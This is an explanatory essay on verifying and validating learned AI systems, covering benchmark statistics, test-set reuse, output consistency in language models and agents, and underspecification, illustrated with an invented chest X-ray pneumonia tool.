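# Verification and validation of AI systems, and why consistency on one standard dataset is not enough

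## What verification, validation and testing mean for a learned system

Engineers verify and validate a product before they rely on it. Verification is checking that a system meets the requirements its builders worked to. Validation is checking that it meets the needs of a specified intended use. Software engineers have used the pair for decades, often as two questions that go back to Boehm (1984), in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*: "Are we building the product right?" for verification, and "Are we building the right product?" for validation.

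Most AI systems now in use are learned systems. Their developers collect examples and run a training procedure that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit the examples, rather than writing out the rules for producing an answer. The usual way to check the result is to score it on a fixed set of test cases. A high, steady score can be good evidence, but it establishes less than either verification or validation would, even though people tend to treat a system with such a score as checked.

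### Two goals and one method

NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI testing by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the main terms. The broadest is evaluation, which means determining whether, or how far, a system meets documented criteria, using a documented method. Verification and validation are both evaluations, with different goals, and NIST takes their definitions from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. To verify a system, evaluators compare it with the specification its developers built it to. To validate it, they compare it with the requirements of a particular application, so they have to know the use, the setting and the organisation that will run the system.

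Testing means measuring one or more characteristics of a system by a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Evaluators also use other evaluation methods, such as interviews with users. One of NIST's examples of a test is counting how many inputs from a specified dataset an AI system answers with the expected response. Such a test uses a standard dataset, or benchmark, which is a fixed, shared collection of test cases with reference answers for scoring and comparing models.

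A benchmark score is a test result that can be used for verification or validation. If a client's contract requires 90% on that dataset, the score verifies whether the system meets that one requirement. It is evidence for validation only to the extent that the test cases resemble the ones the client's staff will encounter.

The terms are not final. NIST still listed the testing standard as a draft outline on its project page at the end of July 2026. It also requested comments on the same definitions when it released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing assessments.

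### A tool that flags pneumonia

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that flags pneumonia, an infection of the lungs, on chest X-rays. (The tool and its figures are invented, but the problems are real ones.) The contract has to contain requirements. A requirement is a statement of what the system must do or must not do, precise enough for someone to check. "The tool shall be accurate and robust" does not qualify. These three do:

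1. On images set aside for testing, the tool flags at least 90% of those in which a panel of radiologists found pneumonia, and at most 20% of those in which the panel found none.
2. Making an image up to 5% brighter or darker changes the tool's answer on no more than 1 image in 100.
3. Masking the letters and markers that technicians place at the edge of an image changes the tool's answer on no more than 1 image in 100.

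The intended use is a separate statement. In the hospital's emergency department, the tool moves flagged X-rays of adult patients to the front of the radiologists' reading queue so that people with pneumonia get treatment sooner. A radiologist still reads every image. Regulators want more detail than this. In draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) recommends that manufacturers describe the inputs and the compatible machines, the users and their training, the setting, the workflow and the degree of automation.

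The first requirement contains two percentages because a single accuracy figure would not distinguish missed diagnoses from false alarms. If 2% of the images show pneumonia, a tool that never flags anything is 98% accurate but misses every case. Haimerl and Reich (2025) point out in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* that the two kinds of error can have very different clinical effects, while standard metrics mostly count errors without weighing the harm.

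If the tool meets all three requirements, it has passed verification, but it can still fail validation. The radiologists in that department may already read every image within ten minutes, in which case reordering the queue won't get anyone treated sooner. Or pneumonia may be rarer there than the people who wrote the contract assumed. If 100 of every 1,000 images show pneumonia, a tool that only just meets the first requirement flags 90 of them, plus 180 of the other 900, so one flag in three is correct. If only 20 in 1,000 show it, the same tool still meets the contract but raises 18 correct flags and 196 false ones. About one flag in twelve is then correct, and most of the people at the front of the queue don't have pneumonia.

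The reverse sounds odder but is just as possible. Say that changes in brightness alter the answer on 3 images in 100, so the tool fails its second requirement. If the hospital's machines hold brightness nearly constant, and a trial in the department shows that patients with pneumonia get antibiotics an hour sooner, the tool serves its intended use anyway. Most likely someone wrote the requirement too strictly for this hospital. (It would start to matter if the hospital replaced its machines.)

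### "Validation sets" and held-out data

Machine-learning researchers use the word "validation" in a sense that conflicts with the one above. They commonly divide their data into three parts. *Data mining in clinical big data*, a guide for medical researchers, repeats the statistician Ripley's definitions of these parts. The training set is for fitting the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The validation set is for tuning, which means choosing between versions of the model. The test set is only for assessing the finished model.

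With 10,000 labelled X-rays, the developers of the pneumonia tool might use 7,000 to train many candidate models under different settings, such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment during training. They would compare the candidates on another 1,000 images and test only the best one on the last 2,000. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, recommends using the test set only once, at the end of the project.

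A third part of the data is needed because data used to choose a model can no longer give a fair estimate of its performance. *Oncologic Imaging and Radiomics*, a review of methods in cancer imaging, explains that each further round of tuning raises the risk of fitting the model to the validation set itself. Suppose 50 candidates are each correct on 85% of images in the long run, and the validation set has only 200 images. Chance alone typically moves each candidate's score by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. If the candidates make their mistakes independently, the best of the 50 will typically score around 90%, with the extra five points due to luck. Real candidates share many of their mistakes, so the gain from luck is usually smaller, but measuring it requires a fresh test set.

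This tuning is not validation in the engineer's sense, but medical journals use the word in both senses. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, reviewed 201 papers on deep learning, the dominant kind of machine learning, for diagnosis from medical images. In 118 of them "validation" meant tuning, in 74 it meant testing the finished algorithm, and in 9 it meant both. A third of the papers (68) did not test on held-out data. A claim like "we validated the model on 1,000 images" may therefore mean that the researchers used those images to pick the best candidate, or that they used them to test the finished model. US device regulations, which FDA quotes, define validation as objective evidence that the requirements for a specific intended use "can be consistently fulfilled", and neither practice meets that definition. FDA asks manufacturers to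 stop using the word for tuning.

A held-out test set provides better evidence than a validation set, though that evidence is also limited. It consists of data that the developers kept out of training but drew from the same probability distribution as the training data. For a hospital's archive of labelled X-rays, this distribution, written *P*(*x*, *y*), gives the probability of each pair of an image *x* and a label *y*. It depends on who falls ill, which patients the doctors send for an X-ray, which machine takes it and who writes the label. If the developers shuffle the archive and set a fifth of it aside for testing, the training and test images both come from the same *P*. The average score on the test images is then a fair estimate of the average score on further images from that *P*.

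The argument gives no estimate for images from another distribution, which is why *Data mining in clinical big data* warns that a test result does not guarantee a correct model and shows only that similar data can give similar results. Keeping the test data secret does not remove this limit, but it lowers the risk that test cases have leaked into the training data. In a programme that NIST (2026) launched in July, developers can submit models for testing on data they never see.

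Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it meets in use. For the X-ray tool, a new machine could produce images with more contrast, which changes *x*. A bad winter could double the share of patients with pneumonia, which changes the mix of *y*. A new disease could produce shadows that look like the old pneumonia, which changes the relation between *x* and *y*. This last change is harder to spot because the images may look ordinary. The FDA uses the term "data drift" for changes over time in the systems that produce a device's inputs, and notes that users may not notice them. Patients, equipment and practice also differ between hospitals, so Kim and colleagues consider a held-out part of one dataset most likely insufficient for judging a diagnostic algorithm.

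### The model is only part of the system

A test-set score usually measures a model, but a hospital buys a system. FDA distinguishes the model, the mathematical construct that produces a prediction from new input data, from the device, which is the whole product. In the X-ray tool, the model takes in a grid of brightness values and returns a number between 0 and 1. The system also includes the software that fetches and resizes images, the threshold above which the number becomes a flag, the queue, and the radiologist's screen.

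Each of these can go wrong even if the model doesn't change. If someone lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, the tool will catch more cases and raise more false alarms. If an update to the archive starts sending side views along with front views, the model will return a number for the side views too, though its training data may not have included any. The developers could rerun the old test on the model after the update and get the same score as before.

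The same distinction holds outside medicine. A shop's chatbot consists of a language model (a model trained on text to produce more text), the shop's instructions to it, the documents it can look up and the filters on its replies. An agent, a system in which a model carries out tasks step by step, also has tools, such as a web browser, that turn the model's outputs into actions. NIST gives the example of an organisation that sets out to measure the security of its AI system but examines only the model. The findings will leave out the infrastructure, so they will not measure the security of the system. Knowledge is also split between companies. The developer of a model knows how it was made but rarely how customers use it, and the reverse is true for the customer. Verification therefore falls naturally to the developer and validation to the customer, though neither has all the information.

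### Why learned systems are harder to check

The expert systems of earlier decades were easier to verify than learned systems because they answered questions by applying rules that people had written down. Engineers could verify them by searching the rules for redundancies and contradictions, and validate them by checking whether they solved the problems they were meant to solve. *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (Kanal, 2019) lists about a dozen software tools that researchers built for this work.

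Ordinary software still allows the same approach. Take a hospital program that must reject any order for more than 4 grams of a painkiller a day. The requirement corresponds to a line of code that compares the dose with 4. A reviewer can find and read that line, then try a dose just below the limit and one just above. In its guidance on health-care software, NIST (1996) described the aim of verification and validation as determining that developers had implemented the requirements correctly and completely, and that these requirements can be traced back to those of the system.

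The pneumonia tool is hard to specify. Nobody can write a rule about pixels that describes what pneumonia looks like, so the developers used learning, with labelled examples in place of the rule. These examples define the task only for the kinds of cases they include, and any mistakes in them become part of the definition. If the training images include no patients with pacemakers, nothing specifies what the tool should do with such a patient, but the trained model will still produce an output.

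No line of code in a learned system corresponds to a requirement. The program that runs the model is short and mostly multiplies and adds. The behaviour depends on the weights, often many millions of them, and a reviewer could not point to the ones that make an imaging tool ignore the markers at the edge of an image. NIST says that the complexity of large models makes individual outputs hard to trace and explain. It adds that engineers usually deal with complexity by checking a system's parts separately and then checking how they fit together, which is often difficult to do with AI. Formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system has a stated property, is not generally achievable for large models. Evaluators can usually get only a probability, and NIST wants them to say so when they report their results.

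Large written programs are also too complex for anyone to check completely, and NIST describes the complexity of AI as similar to that of other systems, with features that make it worse. But a reader can see in a written program where its behaviour changes. In the painkiller program, the switch from accepting to rejecting is visible at 4 grams. A learned model also has boundaries between its answers, but no one wrote them down. Some lie so close to ordinary images that a change too slight for a person to notice can alter the output, and an attacker can search for such changes. Kanal summed up the research on these attacks as a sequence of attack, defence and broken defence.

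He also reported that his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute needed different definitions of robustness for different attacks, and kept having to ask "robust against what?" The second and third requirements for the X-ray tool each specify robustness against one kind of change, brightness and edge markers respectively. A tool that meets both could still change its answer when a technician tilts the image by two degrees.

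## What consistency is and how much a single test dataset can show

An X-ray tool is inconsistent if it changes its answer when a technician tilts the image by two degrees. A chatbot that answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday is inconsistent in a different sense, and a test for one fault won't find the other. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Some of the papers didn't define the term at all.

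### Four senses of consistency

Someone who calls an AI system consistent could mean any of these:

- It gives the same output when someone repeats an input. The X-ray tool returns 0.83 for a file today and 0.83 for the same file tomorrow.
- It gives the same output for equivalent inputs, which differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. A slightly brighter copy of an X-ray is one example, and a question in different words is another.
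- It gives compatible answers to related questions. A language model that accepts a statement should reject its negation, and if it accepts that A implies B and that B implies C, it should accept that A implies C.
- It performs about equally well on different datasets, say 94% on one hospital's images and 95% on another's.

A model can be consistent in all four senses and still be wrong. For example, a language model might answer "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia, however they word the question. It might also answer "no" when they ask whether Canberra is the capital, and lose the same mark on every geography quiz.

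A numerical measure of consistency doesn't show whether a model's answers are correct. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) defines one such measure for equivalent inputs. The model is asked the same question in *k* different wordings, and its score is the number of answers in the largest group that agree, divided by *k*. If seven of ten answers are "Sydney", the score is 0.7, and if all ten are, it is 1, the maximum. The paper states explicitly that the score measures the model's agreement with itself, not with the facts.

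Inconsistency is more informative than consistency. If the X-ray tool changes its yes-or-no answer on 10% of images when someone brightens them, one of the two answers for each of those images must be wrong. Its error rate over the original and brightened images together is therefore at least 5%, and we can work that out without a radiologist. But if the answer never changes, the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

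### What a held-out score guarantees

To find out whether answers are right, evaluators need reference answers. Say the pneumonia tool is correct on 9,500 of 10,000 held-out images. Its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over all images from the same distribution, is probably not exactly 95%, since another 10,000 images would have produced a slightly different count. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for how far a score typically strays, the standard error. For a score *p* on *n* cases that are each right or wrong, it is

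SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 10,000, the standard error is about 0.22 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.4 points, in each direction, so it runs from 94.6% to 95.4%. "95%" means that if evaluators drew many such test sets and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

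Halving the interval takes four times as many cases because *n* is under a square root. A score of 95% on 200 images would be uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way.

The formula is an approximation that relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent cases roughly follows a bell curve. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee without the approximation. The probability that a score on *n* independent cases is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2*n*ε²). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

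ε = √(ln(40) / (2*n*))

For 10,000 cases that is 1.4 points. The bound is wider because it has to hold for every possible accuracy, including 50%, where scores vary most. The approximation is good for a test of this size, so 0.4 is the more useful figure, but someone who needs a bound that doesn't depend on an approximation has to use 1.4.

The approximation gets worse with small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports on 80,000 simulated sets of test results for which the true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Small sets are common because good questions are expensive. One competition mathematics benchmark has 15 problems, so each answer is worth almost 7 percentage points. The paper recommends other intervals, such as Wilson's, which take a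 line or two of code.

The usual formula fails when a system makes no mistakes. Then *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and so is the width of the interval, which wrongly implies that the test proved the system perfect. This case matters because a clean record is what people hope for when a requirement forbids something. A better calculation uses the failure rate, *f*. The chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For *f* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, that chance is about 5%. After 3,000 cases without a failure, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

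If a system handles *n* test cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A system with no failures on 3,000 test X-rays could still fail 50 times a year at a hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays annually. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases would take about three million cases without a failure.

### Three assumptions behind the numbers

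All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the cases the system will handle, and that nobody used the test set to choose the model.

Test cases are often not independent because they come in groups. If the 10,000 X-rays come from 2,000 patients with five images each, a patient with unusual anatomy may cause five mistakes. In the worst case, the tool is right on all of a patient's images or on none, so the test contains only 2,000 independent cases and the interval widens from 0.4 points to 1.0. Miller gives a correction for the range between full independence and this worst case, based on how strongly results within a group are correlated. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

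Checking that the test cases have the same distribution as the cases in use is harder. The hospital's archive at least contains real patients, so it makes sense to ask what population they came from. People who build benchmarks for language models usually write or collect the questions rather than drawing them at random from a population. Miller assumes that the questions come from a hypothetical, infinite population. The interval then describes how the model would do on more questions of the same kind, which may not be the kind that customers ask.

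NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because chance affects which questions ended up in the set. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Such near-ties are common in rankings. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for these calculations, re-analysed one public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

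### Using the same test set again

The remaining assumption is that developers build the model independently of the test, and it is the one they break most easily. A high score is good evidence about other cases only if this assumption holds. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) gives a short proof that for any finite test of a task with infinitely many possible inputs, there is a model that gets every test case right and every other case wrong. The paper compares this to the Volkswagen diesel engines that ran cleanly under the conditions of the emissions test but not in most driving.

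Nobody has to cheat for this to matter. Trying many models on one test set is enough, though the damage depends on how they do it. Suppose a team fixes 1,000 models in advance and then scores all of them on the same 10,000 cases. Hoeffding's bound, extended to cover all the models at once, becomes

ε = √(ln(40*k*) / (2*n*))

where *k* is the number of models. With *k* = 1,000 the bound rises from 1.4 points to 2.3, a modest price. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), a paper on leaderboards, gives the same rate of growth for this case, in which no model depends on the scores of the others.

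But developers usually look at a score, change something and try again, so each new model depends on earlier results. This can make the error much larger, as an extreme example shows. A developer submits 1,000 sheets of random guesses to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions. About half the sheets will score slightly below 50%. The developer reverses every answer on those sheets, so that they score slightly above 50%, and then lets all 1,000 sheets vote on each question. The majority answers will score about 60% on this test. On new questions, the same method will score 50%, because its answers are still random guesses. The error is 10 points, even though the developer never saw a reference answer.

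*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) warns that reusing held-out data can easily lead to overfitting, and proposes a way to do it safely. Buchsbaum and colleagues build on that work with a scheme in which the developer never sees the test and learns only "pass" or "fail", with a little random noise in borderline cases. Under those conditions, *n* test cases can be used to test roughly *n*² models before they have to be replaced. The simpler alternatives are to collect new cases for every test, which is expensive, or to give everyone a new test on the same day, as schools do.

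In practice, reusing a test set seems to do less harm than the theory allows. Organisers of machine-learning competitions often let entrants check their progress against one test set many times, then use a second set once for the final ranking. Comparisons of the two sets of results have found little sign of serious overfitting. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that benchmarks have worked mainly as a way of ranking models. In image recognition, the better model on one dataset has usually been the better one on others too, but accuracy figures have not carried over, even between similar datasets. A reliable ranking may be enough for researchers choosing between two designs. It doesn't help the hospital much, because its contract requires the system to detect 90% of pneumonia cases.

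### What an average hides

Even when every assumption holds, the interval applies only to the average over all cases. If 200 of the 10,000 images in the earlier example show patients with pacemakers, the tool's 500 errors could include 100 on those images and 400 on the other 9,800. Its accuracy would then be 50% for patients with pacemakers and 95.9% for everyone else. The overall score would still be 95%, with an interval of 0.4 points either way.

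The overall score would also barely change if the tool got worse for this group. If its accuracy on pacemaker patients fell from 95.9% to 50%, the average would drop by only 0.9 points, which a developer could easily attribute to a slightly harder set of images.

The remedy is to report a separate score for each group, but each group may then have too few cases. With 200 images, an accuracy of 50% is uncertain by 7 points either way. If a group makes up 0.1% of the cases, the test set contains about ten of them, too few to conclude much. Bowyer and colleagues make the same point about large language benchmarks with many sub-tasks, where evaluators should treat each sub-task separately and so have only small samples. Someone also has to think of the group beforehand, and the data must show who belongs to it. If the archive doesn't record who has a pacemaker, no one can calculate a score for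 those patients.

An average can also hide whether a system fails on the same cases every time. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, and more of the variation came from some questions being harder than others. On the logic problems, more of the variation came from models giving different answers to the same question.

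### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score *z* for every token it could output next. The software around it converts these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature, and then draws a token at random using those probabilities. If the only two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. Developers use this randomness partly because it makes the text more varied.

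Evaluators can reduce the resulting noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. The benefit is limited because repeated answers to the same question are not independent cases. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance of the score, and the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

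Another option is to set the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Miller advises against doing this just to get steadier scores, because it changes the system under test. On a true-or-false test, for example, a model's chance of answering correctly might range evenly from one-third to 1, depending on the question. At a temperature of 1, it would average 67%. At zero, it would score 75%, because it would always correctly answer the questions on which its chance was above one-half and always miss the rest. If a company tested this model at zero but ran its chatbot at 1, the steadier score would overstate the chatbot's accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

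Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs either, because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But adding the two 0.004s first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A language model performs a huge number of additions, and their order can depend on the hardware and on how many prompts the computer processes together (the batch size). The differences are usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may change too.

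Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect at temperature zero. They ran four models on mathematics and programming benchmarks in 12 set-ups, combining two types of processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. When one small reasoning model (a model that writes out long working before it answers) used a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy on the AIME'24 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared. Where one pair of runs diverged, the two most likely next tokens in the second run were "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%.

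The 9-point variation is the worst result in the study. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three answers. On a larger mathematics benchmark, the same model varied by 1 point. The two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24, probably because an early change has less text in which to grow.

Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, which concluded that changing server load is the main reason online AI services give varying outputs. More users mean larger batches of requests, so the answer one person gets can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, and customers can't control that number.

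### The wording of the prompt

Equivalent prompts produce more variation. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, cite an earlier experiment in which trivial changes to a prompt's format changed accuracy by up to 76 points. Their own study varied the wording. They took questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, had a language model rephrase them, and discarded any version that failed automatic checks for equal meaning. They then gave the remaining versions to 13 models with random sampling turned off.

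Rewording the questions typically changed average accuracy by only 0 to 5 points, but it also changed the answers to individual questions. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of one set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, and 93.6% when scored by its most common result across the different wordings of each problem. Yet for 15% of the problems, its results conflicted between wordings. The total hardly changed because the questions it got wrong only after rewording were largely offset by those it answered correctly only after rewording.

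Up to 47% of the question sets produced conflicting results, but figures that high came from small models. Larger models were more consistent, though none was completely consistent. On the factual questions, a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" also counted as a conflict, and some of the small models could answer almost none of these questions correctly. The rewording was also imperfect. People who checked a sample agreed in 92–98% of cases that two versions had exactly the same meaning, so a few of the conflicts may be reasonable responses to different questions.

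### Succeeding every time

Variation matters more when a system has to get the same job right repeatedly. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p*ᵏ. For *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 8, that is 43%. Published results often use a measure that gives higher scores, pass@*k*, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same *p*, pass@8 is above 99.99%.

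The calculation doesn't work if *p* is an average over different tasks. Imagine two customer-service agents that both average 90%. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task. The second always succeeds on nine of ten equally common types of request and always fails on the tenth. If each agent attempts one randomly chosen task eight times, the chance of eight successes is 43% for the first agent and 90% for the second. The second agent is also easier to manage, because it fails consistently on one type of request and staff can learn to handle those requests themselves.

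*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that separates the two. It is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs. A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and as 0 if it succeeds half the time. Over many runs, the first customer-service agent would score 0.64 and the second 1.

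They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Consistency from run to run was low for all the models, and agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. Newer models were much more accurate but not reliably more consistent, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their runs differ more. The evidence is limited to two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and each was run with a single design of agent software.

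Unpredictable failures matter more when nobody reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work. If the same agent issues refunds without review, each failure reaches a customer.

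## Why models with the same score can behave differently in use

A developer can train two models on the same X-rays, score both at 95% on the same test set, and then see one of them fail at the next hospital while the other works as well as before. Nothing in the two scores would have warned her. The argument for why this happens has four premises:

1. A score limits a model's errors only on average, and only on data like the test data.
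2. One training procedure can produce many models with about the same score.
3. Those models can behave differently on other data.
4. In use, models meet other data.

The score alone therefore doesn't show which of the models will work. Two of the premises are only about what can happen, so how much this matters in practice depends largely on how often it does. The argument also applies only to models with similar scores. Rankings of image classifiers often carry over to new test sets, so a model that scores 95% is usually a better choice than one that scores 80%.

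### Two rules for the same X-rays

Suppose that technicians at one hospital put a marker on the X-rays they take at the bedside of patients too ill to stand, who have pneumonia more often than other patients. In this invented archive, the marker appears on 95% of the images with pneumonia and is missing from 95% of the rest. A model that flagged every marked image and ignored the lungs would be 95% accurate. Suppose that another model relies on the appearance of the lungs and is also 95% accurate.

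At a second hospital, technicians mark each X-ray to show which room they took it in, and the marker matches the diagnosis only half the time. If pneumonia looks the same there, the rule based on the lungs is still right on 95% of images, but the rule based on the marker is right on only 50%.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for example from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, identifying the hospital was enough for a reasonably good prediction. The token is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the dataset but has no dependable link to it elsewhere.

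Although the lung rule and the marker rule have equal scores, they don't make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, their results on 10,000 test images from the first hospital look like this:

| | Marker rule right | Marker rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lung rule right | 9,025 | 475 |
| Lung rule wrong | 475 | 25 |

The rules disagree on 950 images, or 9.5%. On the 500 images where the marker contradicts the diagnosis, the lung rule gets 475 right and the marker rule gets none. So the test set contains plenty of evidence to tell the rules apart, but averaging over all the images hides it. To find it, the developer would have to compare the models image by image, or suspect the marker and score those 500 images separately.

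It is optimistic to assume that models make their mistakes independently. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained the language model RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks, changing only the random seed. This number fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. On a task that involved classifying sentences as positive or negative, the average accuracy was 95.7%. If the mistakes had been independent, two runs would have disagreed on about 8% of sentences, but they disagreed on only 1.9%. Runs that start from the same pretrained model seem to fail on many of the same hard cases. On a harder task with two possible answers and an accuracy of 73%, the runs disagreed on 32% of cases, closer to the 39% expected if mistakes were independent.

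If two models make exactly the same mistakes on a dataset, comparing their answers on it cannot distinguish them, even if they use very different rules.

### How far a score reaches

A test score can also put an upper bound on the error rate for data that differs somewhat from the test data. Suppose the cases in use are of the same kinds as those in the test and differ only in their proportions. If no kind of case is more than *r* times as common in use as in the test, each test error can count at most *r* times as much, so the error rate in use is at most *r* times the test error rate. For example, if a model makes errors on 5% of test cases and *r* = 2, it will make errors on at most 10% of cases in use, whatever rule it has learned.

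This bound helps only when the shift is small. In the marker example, images on which the marker contradicts the diagnosis rise from 5% of the total in the test to 50% in use, so *r* is 10 and the bound is 50%, which is exactly the marker rule's error rate in use. If some cases in use have no counterpart in the test, such as X-rays of children in a tool tested on adults, there is no finite *r* and the score gives no bound for those cases.

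### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that equal scores with different behaviour are common in deep learning. Their definition applies to a pipeline, which the 2022 journal version describes as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. A pipeline chooses a predictor *f* from some class *F*, usually by trying to make its average loss on the training distribution *P* small:

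R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

Here ℓ is a penalty for the difference between the output *f*(*x*) and the label *y*, and E is the average over pairs drawn from *P*. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(*f*) is the error rate. The set *F*\* contains the predictors that the pipeline could return with R near its lowest value. The pipeline is underspecified if *F*\* contains many different predictors. A good held-out score shows that the developer's model is in *F*\*, but not which member it is.

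The same problem arises in much simpler models, such as the epidemic model that D'Amour and colleagues use as an example. In the standard model, each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for *D* days on average, so early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/*D* per day. This rate is 0.25 both when β = 0.5 and *D* = 4 and when β = 0.35 and *D* = 10. A forecaster who has only the early case counts can't tell these epidemics apart, yet 15% of the population is infectious at the peak of the first and 36% at the peak of the second. More counts from the same early weeks would make the estimate of the growth rate more precise, but they wouldn't show which epidemic is under way.

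Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, a name from Breiman's work in 2001. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models in a given class whose test error is within a tolerance ε of a reference model's error. The number of models in this set doesn't determine how much they differ. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the number of near-equal models from how often they disagree and from whether they use different features to reach the same answer. The lung and marker rules agree on 9,050 of the 10,000 images in the table, but for unrelated reasons.

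The other models a developer could have produced matter even to a hospital that buys only one, because the score is often the hospital's only evidence about the model it has. Also, if the developer retrains the model for an update, the hospital gets a new member of *F*\*, which could rely on the marker even if the old one didn't.

### Stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues look for such differences with stress tests, each of which checks one required behaviour that an average score does not check. They describe three kinds:

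- A stratified test divides the test data into groups and scores each one separately. For the X-ray tool, the groups might be age bands, or images on which the marker does and doesn't match the diagnosis.
- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a specified way, such as images from a new machine.
- A contrastive test compares a model's answers to matched inputs, such as an X-ray with and without its marker.

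The hospital's contract already contains two contrastive tests, one for brightness and one for masked edge markers. The marker rule would fail the masking test badly, even on images from the hospital where it scores 95%. The masking test doesn't need diagnoses, because it only measures how often the answer changes.

A stress test can help predict performance in use only if its results resemble those on real data. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) checked this with chest X-ray classifiers trained on images from one scanner, or from patients of one recorded sex. It compared the classifiers' results on simulated versions of the missing kinds of images with their results on real ones. The simulations correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in every case for scanners and in 83% of cases for recorded sex. These results are encouraging, but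 the direction of a change is easier to predict than its size, and the testers had to know which shift to simulate.

### Changing only the random seed

To find out whether real pipelines are underspecified, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model many times, varying only choices that should be arbitrary, such as the random seed. They then gave all the models the same stress tests. If models with equal held-out scores get different stress-test results, the cause can't be a better design or better data, because the models shared both.

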